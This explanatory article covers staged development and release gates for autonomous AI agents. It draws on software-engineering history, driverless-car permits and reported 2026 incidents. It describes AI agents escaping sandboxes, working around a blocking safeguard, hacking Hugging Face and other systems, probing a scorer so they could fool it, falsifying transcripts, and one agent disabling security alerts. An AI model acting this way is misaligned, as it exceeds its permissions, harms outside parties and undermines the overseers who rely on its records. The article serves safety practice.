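# Staged development of autonomous AI agents: prototypes, reviews, redesign and release gates

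## What a staged development cycle is

Staged development means building an autonomous AI agent in rounds. The developer builds a version it expects to change, reviews what that version would do in the world, redesigns it, and then uses stated evidence to decide whether to give the agent more access. If the evidence falls short, another round begins. Engineers and product managers worked out most of this procedure in the 1980s for ordinary software and new products in general. It suits AI agents because an agent can act on the outside world while its developer is still building it, so the developer has to make decisions about access before launch.

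A model is the program at the core of an AI system. It uses a very large set of numbers to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. In reinforcement learning (RL), one form of training, the developer has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and strengthens the behaviour that scored well. An autonomous agent is an AI system that uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database, without a person approving each step.

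Developers usually run an early agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to prevent what runs in it from affecting anything outside, though the isolation sometimes fails. They test the agent with evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, and a behaviour evaluation measures what it tends to do, including whether it follows its instructions and stays within its permissions. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm, such as a trained refusal or a monitor that can stop a run. In internal deployment, the developer's staff use the model for practical work, before or without a public release.

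### The four steps

The loop consists of a prototype, a review, a redesign and a gate. A prototype is a version of the agent that the developer builds to test and change and has not yet approved for its intended use. It runs within a stage, a period in which the agent has a fixed set of users, tools and permissions. The gate is the decision on whether the agent may move to the next stage. If a prototype fails its review, the developer redesigns it without giving it more access, so one stage can include several rounds of the loop.

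| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A purpose, the risks still open, a fixed set of users, tools and permissions | A working agent and records of its runs |
| Review | The working agent, the run records, evaluations of capability and behaviour | A list of unwanted actions, seen or likely, with a judgement of how serious each one is |
| Redesign | The list of unwanted actions | A changed agent, changed safeguards or narrower permissions, and new tests built from the failures |
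| Gate | The changed agent, its results on old and new tests, a plan for the next stage | A decision: wider access, the same access, less access, another round, or an end to the project |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full development cycle. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had given some of its staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. Under monitoring, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. In one internal test, it had instructions to report its results only on a company channel, but it got out of its sandbox and published them on a public site. Other people working on the same benchmark picked up the method before the company took the post down. In another case, a safeguard blocked the model's attempt to reach other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model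 worked around the block.

OpenAI paused access. For the redesign, it built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, gave users a better view of what a session was doing, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can halt it. For the release gate, it replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored access at the same limited level as before.

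The evidence for that last decision, to restore access, is thin in places. OpenAI gives no counts for the replay and concedes that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour. It also designed the test and judged the results itself. It reports no serious circumvention since then, but that covers several weeks, a short record for a type of model whose single runs may last days or weeks. Still, OpenAI acted in the right order. It paused access before the redesign and restored it only after a test that included the old failures.

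Loops can be much quicker than this. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a team that runs two, one inside the other. In the fast loop, an evaluator might notice that the agent skipped a check of the customer's address. The team then traces the omission to one part of the agent's written instructions, corrects that part and tests again. Only versions that do at least as well as the current one go on to live trials, and signals from live use drive a slower loop of larger design changes. The team does not retest the full set of instructions after each small correction. This is reasonable for an agent that follows fixed routines, but it would be hard to defend after a change to the model's training, which can alter behaviour that nobody was checking. The rule for entering live trials also has a limit, because it only requires a new version to match the current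 one, which may itself perform poorly.

### From a sequence to a loop

The simplest alternative is a one-way sequence. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) maps agent development onto the traditional software sequence of requirements, design, development, testing and deployment. The list of tasks is fine, and its testing phase allows for the agent's unpredictability, but the testing comes too late. Microsoft's *Waterfall, waterfall* reproduces a passage in which Winston Royce, whose 1970 article is the usual source for this "waterfall" model, describes the bare sequence as risky. Testing at the end is the first time anyone experiences the system's behaviour instead of analysing it, and a bad result then forces a major redesign.

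*A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) describes a repeating cycle in which the largest remaining risks determine the next step. Boehm acknowledges that the waterfall model already allowed some feedback between neighbouring stages and an early trial build. Each cycle of the spiral begins with the team setting out its objectives, the alternative ways of meeting them, and the constraints. The team then compares the alternatives, identifies the main uncertainties, and tries to resolve them at a reasonable cost, using a prototype, a simulation, a user survey or another suitable method. The cycle ends with a review, in which the product's stakeholders examine the results along with the plan and resources for the next cycle. They then commit to continuing, or stop if the case for the project has collapsed.

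TRW, the American defence contractor where Barry Boehm worked, used the spiral to build a set of in-house programming tools. Round 0, a feasibility study, took two person-months. It ruled out one candidate design, a single shared computer system, because the company had to keep projects of different security classifications apart. Round 1 took twelve person-months and replaced the vague aim of a significant gain in productivity with the target of doubling it in five years, for $10,000 a person. Much later, during the detailed design of one tool, the engineers saw that they could reuse parts of another. They went back to the requirements and ended up with a cheaper and more capable tool. In a strict sequence, they would have discovered the chance to reuse those parts only after writing the code.

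Most of the projects that fully adopted the tools were twice as productive as a cost model predicted for traditional methods. But fewer projects adopted them than TRW had expected, because the team had underestimated the risk that projects would refuse the operating system the tools ran on. Boehm acknowledges the weakness behind this, which is that the spiral depends on people who can tell which risks are large. An inexperienced team may work out the easy parts in great detail, leave the hard parts vague, and produce "an illusion of progress" while heading for disaster.

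The gate has a separate origin in new-product management. The business scholar Robert Cooper used the term "Stage-Gate" in print in 1988, and *Stage-gate systems* (Cooper, 1990) presented the system to managers as a new tool. *The Stage-Gate Model*, a current description by Cooper, has five stages from concept to launch, with a gate before each. At each gate, the senior managers who control the money and staff for the next stage examine deliverables agreed in advance, judge the project's readiness and business value, and choose Go, Kill, Hold or Recycle. The company never commits the whole budget at once, which Cooper compares to five-card stud poker, where the bets grow as the players learn more. He also says that the process in practice is "anything but linear", with much circling back within and between stages. His claims of success need some caution because he holds the trademark in Canada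 and Europe and the page promotes services built on the method.

Both men were concerned with the project's own interests. Boehm's list of the ten main software risks includes staff shortages, unrealistic budgets and the wrong user interface, and every item is a danger to the people building or buying the software. Cooper was concerned with the company's money. A bad decision about an agent can also harm outsiders who had no part in it, so a gate for agents has to govern what the agent may touch as well as what the company spends. Current practice does not fully reflect this difference. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that public guidance from the AI developer Anthropic, from Microsoft and from the toolmaker LangChain starts with choosing a use case, building an agent that can handle it, and improving it through evaluation and feedback. The purpose of this loop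 is to make the agent work.

### Two meanings of "staged"

The word "staged" has two meanings here. Stages of development concern which people and systems the agent may interact with while its developer is building it. Stages of release concern how many outsiders can use it. The most commonly cited early example of staged release is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI published in steps during 2019. The two kinds of stage can vary independently. An unreleased agent used by a dozen employees may have permission to change the company's live systems, while an agent with a million outside users may only be able to read a help page.

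The six-step pipeline in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) includes both kinds of staging. The first four steps are staged development. The developer replays recorded failures, tests the agent in simulation, lets it use tools in a sandbox while testers attack it, and then runs it in "shadow mode", where it has read-only access and its actions have no side effects. The fifth step is a limited rollout to real use, with fast rollback to an earlier version, and the sixth is continuous monitoring. Between the fourth and fifth steps, the agent may gain the power to act and new users at the same time. Making these changes one at a time would make it easier to tell which one caused a failure.

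Internal deployment fits the two meanings least well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and notes that it comes in many types and degrees. By that definition, a model that only employees use is already deployed, even though nobody outside the company can obtain it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment.

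The first stages can begin even earlier, during reinforcement learning (RL), when an agent may already be using tools and attempting tasks and so can do harm. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any RL run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). This would put a gate inside the training process, well before there is a product to release.

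### Why agents need the cycle more than chatbots

A chatbot's answer has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it, so every output gets an informal check. That check is weak if the person is careless or means harm. An agent sends messages or deletes files itself, and a reviewer may not find out until afterwards.

Errors also add up over a long run. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one such action is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, over 20 steps, and about 63% over 1,000 steps. To keep the chance to 1% over 1,000 steps, the developer would have to reduce the rate to roughly one in 100,000 steps. These figures are illustrative, and assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. If the rate doubles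 to 0.2% halfway through, the 63% becomes about 78%. However, many unwanted actions are trivial, and an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and undo it.

OpenAI observed that each step an agent takes can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved, so checking steps separately is not enough. Reviewers can learn a good deal about a chatbot from single answers, but to review an agent they have to look at whole runs, which take longer to produce and read.

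An agent's behaviour also depends on the files, permissions, error messages and stray instructions it encounters, and OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. In the publication incident, staff had told the model to report internally, but the benchmark's own instructions were for participants to post their results publicly, and the model followed those. A test without that conflict would not have revealed the problem. This is why a development cycle has to include some limited, monitored use in real conditions, and why the limits matter so much during that use.

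Developers don't always need to repeat the cycle many times. Boehm said that how much testing or planning is enough depends on the risk of doing too little. One cycle may be enough for an agent that can only read a public timetable.

### What makes an agent mature

Engineers commonly use "maturity" to describe how a product is built. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out stages that run from prototype through alpha, beta and production to "mature". The prototype is a single-file script with manual testing, while the mature system has continuous learning, live comparison of versions and self-improvement loops. These features show something about the team's tools but very little about whether the agent will keep to its permissions. Continuous learning even makes a release gate less reliable, because the agent keeps changing after it passes review and is then not quite the same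 agent that was reviewed.

In staged development, a mature agent is one whose authority to act rests on evidence from earlier stages, not on capability alone. Cooper's readiness criteria come close to this, since managers at a gate must judge whether a project is mature enough for the next stage specifically. Boehm's later work, *The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model*, goes further and treats a shortfall in evidence as a risk that the project must have a plan to cover before its backers commit to proceed. A missing test result therefore counts against the agent. Safety cases start from the same presumption. Buhl and colleagues define them as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context.

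Maturity in this sense describes an agent with a particular set of permissions. An agent may be mature for drafting replies but still a prototype for sending them. It can also stop being mature when the developer changes the underlying model, even if the new model is better at everything. OpenAI's earlier models generally stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but its long-running model often kept trying. The earlier models' good record came from models that stopped, so it didn't show how one that kept trying would behave.

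## Choosing the stages and the authority given at each

Seven settings define a stage: who uses the agent, which tools it has, what it can reach over a network, which data it can read, which actions it may take without a person's approval, how long one run may last, and whether someone can undo what it does. A developer designs the sequence by deciding where each setting starts, how far it should eventually go, and which to relax first.

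These settings are separate from the agent's ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as the developer's choice. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. A developer therefore has to limit both the agent's tools and its freedom to use them.

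The settings also affect each other. An agent that can read private customer records is fairly safe if it can't send anything out, and an agent with internet access is fairly safe if it holds nothing private, but an agent with both permissions can leak the records. Unlike the other settings, reversibility can often be improved without changing the agent. For example, the developer can keep backups so that deletions are reversible, which may be easier than training the agent to delete less. The developer has no similar way to reverse an email that has already reached a customer.

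### Raising one setting at a time

Changing one setting at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to find and lets the developer revoke one permission while the rest of the stage keeps running. The other limits stay in place during the change, so a failure does less damage.

OpenAI restored its models' authority in stages after they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test in July 2026. It had first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. The strictest controls applied to cyber-related work and to Astra, a model that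 might have had critical hacking ability. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, while many other jobs stayed paused.

Widening one setting at a time is slow. Suppose each of the seven settings can be either narrow or wide, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. This sequence passes through eight of them, with seven gates on the way. If each gate takes a month, the launch comes seven months after the start. The agent also gets all seven wider permissions only at the last step, so a failure that depends on having them all can't appear earlier. It makes sense to begin with permissions whose failures are easy to reverse and leave the ones that make correction difficult until last.

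Only some changes to an agent need a full gate. *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts changes into three tiers. Minor edits to the wording of an agent's instructions need only automated tests. Connecting a new tool needs those tests and a colleague's review. Greater autonomy, a new category of tool, a different model or a changed safeguard needs approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. AWS's reason for the tiers is that heavy approval for every change slows routine work, and people bypass it in emergencies.

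The lowest tier rests on the doubtful assumption that a small change of wording can't materially alter what an agent does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Automated tests would catch a mistake like that only if someone had thought to check the alerts.

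### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI published a scheme with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review of both the model and its safeguards to advance. The company may also refer decisions about advancement to its internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

During research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes. It relies most on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet rely fully on a model's alignment, its tendency to act as its developer intends. Frontier training has no live internet access. OpenAI has three reasons for making controls strict at this stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The models haven't finished the safety training and review required for release. Research can also involve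 much larger set-ups than a public product, and OpenAI once put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. Finally, training produces many actions that nobody checks individually.

In internal deployment, the model works outside the sandbox and can reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure. Isolation gives much less protection here, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, monitoring and classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. 日本時事新聞 reports that before a model leaves the sandbox, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of employees' coding work to see how it tends to behave. Employees who use Codex, the company's coding agent, must by default use a feature that checks potentially risky actions and hands them back to the user.

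External deployment exposes the model to many more kinds of users and tasks, including users who want it to do harm. Alignment and classifiers remain the main protections, but OpenAI also investigates after the event and can connect suspicious activity across several accounts. It has outsiders test its most capable models before release. It also reserves some abilities for vetted users, such as security specialists and life scientists, so users don't all get the same authority even after a model is released.

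Across the three stages, the main protection shifts from limiting what the model can reach to trusting how it tends to behave. This order is reasonable because the developer learns more about the model's behavior over time. The weak point is the move from research to internal deployment, which can change the users, tools, data and network access all at once. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. A developer that adopted the scheme could divide the internal stage further, for example by letting the agent read source code before it can edit any, and by giving it access to live infrastructure last.

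### Internal use is not a laboratory test

During staff use, the agent works on real code, sends real messages and uses real infrastructure. When it disabled those security alerts, it weakened a real defence. Staff use is therefore more than a final laboratory test, even though the users are employees, the product is unreleased and the company can stop at any time.

The consequences can also reach people outside the company. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such a failure to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board. The same article reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. An internal agent's errors can therefore enter the software that trains and tests the next model. If an agent can edit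 the code that scores evaluations, a fault at this stage could make every later gate less reliable.

Internal deployment therefore needs its own gate, much as public release does. annawang (2026) proposes a compulsory waiting period in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would register a fingerprint of each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with an auditor. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days, initially ten and possibly rising to 90. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as needing the new model to counter a harmful one.

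The proposed ten-day minimum would stop a manager in a hurry from cutting the tests short, but it wouldn't ensure that the testing is good. If a single run lasts a week, ten days is enough time to finish one run but not to fix a fault and run it again. annawang accepts that long runs and large groups of agents may need a longer wait. A minimum period would work best alongside stated exit conditions, so that a developer with poor results couldn't pass just by waiting.

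Staff use only partly tests whether an agent is ready for public release. OpenAI warns that its internal use reflects how its researchers work, so the findings may not apply in other settings. Engineers at an AI company probably write clearer instructions than most customers and are more likely to notice when something looks odd.

### The user's role

Permission to act without approval has several levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five, according to the part that the user plays.

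| User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request and suggests actions | The plan and every important decision |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and works on its own tasks alongside the user | The plan, with the power to take over any task |
| Consultant | Plans and does the work, stopping for advice | Feedback and pauses, but no direct takeover |
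| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Yes or no, and any passwords the agent needs |
| Observer | Works alone throughout and finds its own way past obstacles | An emergency off-switch, with logs to read |

Requiring a user's approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The essay warns that users who stop paying attention will approve almost anything, and that a badly aligned agent could exploit this. The agent may also fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. In one of the essay's examples, an observer-level agent can earn money by itself, while an approver-level agent needs one click from its user. The two pose similar risks. Approval is a safeguard only if users refuse bad requests, and a developer can measure how often they do by planting some bad requests.

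The essay proposes autonomy certificates that record the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body, such as a government agency or the testing nonprofit METR, would issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would then run private tests. Each certificate would cover a particular model, set of instructions, set of tools and environment. A developer that added a tool that could change a database would have to renew the certificate, but a minor update could go through a quicker review.

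The proposed test is less convincing, because it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed but doesn't check whether it keeps to its permissions. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen pass rate, it counts as observer-level, the top level. If it doesn't, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it does. With a required rate of 90%, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 93% with advice would count as consultant-level. But an agent that scored 95% alone by using passwords nobody had given it would count as observer-level. The outside body would also need behaviour evaluations before it could certify anything about safety.

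Sources also disagree about where the stages should lead. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages: assisted agents, collaborative agents, supervised autonomy, and full autonomy under human governance. It calls for evidence of safety and predictability before each advance, but presents full autonomy as the eventual goal. The Knight Institute essay's view, that a developer can choose any level and stay there, is more useful for design because some agents, such as one that makes payments, may never need to work without an approver, however good their record.

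### Permits for driverless cars

Cheng and colleagues take automated driving as their model, and California has put a version of that model into law. The California DMV announced the current rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A manufacturer first tests its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy them commercially. Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks* lists a minimum of 50,000 miles per testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Each phase also requires a safety case, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, which contrasts this with less prescriptive rules in at least 26 other states.

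California's sequence removes the driver before it allows commercial service, so the manufacturer doesn't face both changes at once. Heavy vehicles, which can do more damage, need ten times as many miles. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can impose targeted operating restrictions, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, so it can respond to trouble without ending the whole programme. It can also revoke a permit for reasons that include "unreasonable risk". But Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define the term, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to know in advance what would lead to revocation.

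Meeting the mileage requirement is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of a serious crash is *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 50,000 miles without a serious crash show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no worse than about one per 17,000 miles, which would be a terrible rate for a human driver. The requirement does ensure that the manufacturer has tested on real roads, but most of the argument for deployment has to come from the safety case.

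Stages are also harder to design for agents than for cars, because an agent may gain new tools along the way while a car keeps the same steering and brakes. Cheng and colleagues expect agents to mature faster than cars because digital feedback is quick and the physical risks are lower. However, a faulty digital agent can repeat an error for thousands of customers before anyone reviews the first case.

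### A coding agent, stage by stage

A hypothetical company wants its coding agent to handle one million tasks a day. In each task, a customer describes a bug or a new feature, and the agent reads the code, edits it, runs tests and asks to merge the result into the shared code that everyone uses. The company defines a serious unwanted action as one that destroys data, exposes private information or exceeds the agent's permissions.

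The company writes its exit conditions before it starts. AWS warns that approvers without stated criteria make inconsistent decisions, and that a company that never tests its rollback may discover during an incident that it doesn't work. In this example, every run lasts at most an hour, and the agent never has open internet access.

| Stage | Users and volume | What the agent may do | Condition for leaving |
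|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Test team; 30,000 tasks | Edit copies of old code and run tests without approval; no live data or passwords | No serious unwanted action; a pass on every test built from an earlier failure |
| Proposals only | Staff engineers; 1,000 tasks a day for 30 days | Read current company code and suggest changes, which engineers copy in by hand | No suggestion that would have caused a serious unwanted action |
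| Staff use with approval | Staff engineers; 2,000 tasks a day for 50 days | Edit a separate working copy; merge, delete or send messages only after a person approves | No serious unwanted action; staff refuse at least 95% of planted bad requests; engineers can undo any merge within ten minutes |
| 1% of customers | 10,000 tasks a day for 30 days | The same actions on the customer's code, with the customer as approver | No serious unwanted action; volunteer customers refuse at least 95% of planted bad requests; rollback works in a live drill |
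| General release | All customers; one million tasks a day | The same actions | None; a serious unwanted action triggers a review and, if necessary, narrower permissions |

The agent has more autonomy in the sandbox than at any later stage, because nothing it does there should affect anyone outside. It loses the power to act when it is first given current code, and later regains part of that power. The company can't always change one setting at a time, because real requests come with real users and new customers bring their own code. But the company gives the agent no new powers when it admits customers, and general release changes only the number of customers and tasks.

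At some point, customers also have to take over approval from the company's staff. If each decision takes two minutes, 2,000 tasks a day require about 67 hours of staff time. A million tasks a day would require about 33,000 hours, or more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days, which is more than the company can supply. Some customers won't recognise a dangerous change, so the company repeats the test with planted requests on volunteers.

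The arithmetic used for the cars also gives an upper limit on the agent's failure rate after a clean record. After 30,000 sandbox tasks without a serious unwanted action, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, or 100 a day at full volume. After 100,000 tasks in staff use, the limit falls to 30 a day, and after 300,000 customer tasks it falls to ten. Lowering it to one a day would require three million clean tasks, which would take 300 days with 1% of customers. These limits assume that the company notices every failure and that later tasks resemble earlier ones.

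So the agent could pass every gate and still cause several serious incidents per day after general release. This is a strong reason to keep requiring approval for merges and deletions at that stage. If the company later wants the agent to merge changes without approval, it should treat that version as a prototype and start again in the sandbox, then with its own staff, because none of the earlier stages tested the agent without someone who could refuse a merge.

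## Testing prototypes without harming outsiders

Giving an agent freedom in a sandbox is safe only while the isolation holds. If the isolation fails, this first stage can be more dangerous than any later one, because the developer knows least about the agent's behavior then and has often switched off safeguards to measure its full ability.

Testers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards during a capability evaluation. If a model refuses a hacking task, the tester doesn't learn whether the model has the ability to do it, which a malicious user might later unlock. Refusals and cautious instructions change what the agent attempts, so the tester has to remove them. A monitor that reads the run and alerts a person doesn't make the agent less able, so the tester can leave it on. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents without its usual product safeguards and without its monitors, and the agents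 broke into another company's systems.

### The Hugging Face incident

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran such tests to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need on release. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but those running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in.

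From July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 that found a way to exchange messages (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

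The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into a customer's environment at Modal, a cloud company, and a user's account on a service OpenAI hasn't named. Inside OpenAI's own network, they were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for part of its security monitoring. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

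Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Most already had the codes they needed, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

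Locking up the answers would stop an agent that is searching for them, but not one that is investigating the scorer. In both cases, it would help to remove the impossible tasks that the developer can identify and to give the agent credit for reporting that a task can't be done.

The agents also influenced one another. During the main phase of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they took part to help the group. Some agents refused. Testing one agent at a time probably wouldn't have revealed any of this.

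Running many agents at once can make an escape likely even if each agent is unlikely to escape. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, and that the chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If the agents can pass messages, one success may be enough to let them all out. A developer should therefore limit how many agents run at once and what each one may do.

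The three outside investigators spent a total of only six days at OpenAI, mostly on the events of July 7 to 13, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. They took no payment and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they didn't check OpenAI's own report or examine how the company had responded. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Reviewers can't fully rely on a test's records if the agents can alter them.

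### The assumption that failed

OpenAI had tested the sandbox that isolated its agents from the internet and from each other, and assumed that it would hold. But to let agents install software, the company had connected the sandbox to a shared service that could reach the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online, and they also used the service to leave each other messages.

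There was little else to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had no such monitoring on the ExploitGym runs, even though they tested how well the agents could break into software.

OpenAI later found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A model's good safety record in a product is therefore weak evidence of how safely it will behave in a test without them.

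OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve how well its monitors recognise this type of behaviour, so the replay probably overstates how well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

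Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured, dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's agents had instead escaped through previously unknown flaws. A developer therefore needs to check the configuration of each test as well as the strength of the sandbox.

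### Pauses, stronger isolation and the cost of monitoring

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model and paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. It restarted the largest run on August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026).

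The break-in was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI also couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra, which it says wasn't involved in the break-in. The company told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though it had made them more urgent.

Some of OpenAI's changes directly address the July failure. The company now requires stronger isolation for any research that runs model-written code. It has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed its network controls so that one compromised service shouldn't open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. Planning for some part of the system to fail is better than trying to make one barrier perfect.

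OpenAI also required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. The investigators examine the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), and can alert staff.

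OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it during training. If inference made up 60% of the compute in a training run, monitoring all of it would add 12% to the run's total. OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers, but it hasn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate the total cost.

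Forlini reports that experts told Fortune OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July attack. If monitoring costs 20% as much as the inference it covers, it would cost the same amount after $20 million to $75 million of inference. Avoiding such investigations may therefore not justify the expense for a company that spends heavily on computing. Preventing harm to outsiders and weeks of delay to research are better reasons for monitoring.

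Monitoring a model's chain of thought is an imperfect safeguard because the written reasoning doesn't always match what drives the model's behaviour. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designs its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The July evidence is mildly reassuring. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, but the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. A later model might behave differently, particularly if its training penalised it for what it wrote in its chain of thought.

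### Noticing is not stopping

OpenAI noticed signs of trouble several times before its agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July 5 response were still unaware of the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged activity that staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
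| July 5 | Heavy agent activity had put a shared service out of action the day before | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the tests; agents had regained internet access by July 8 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials, after the attack on Hugging Face | Staff began stopping the runs and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching agents' records was "101 of agent monitoring". In June, however, the alert worked and staff chose to continue, so better monitoring wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated the early signs contributed to the incident.

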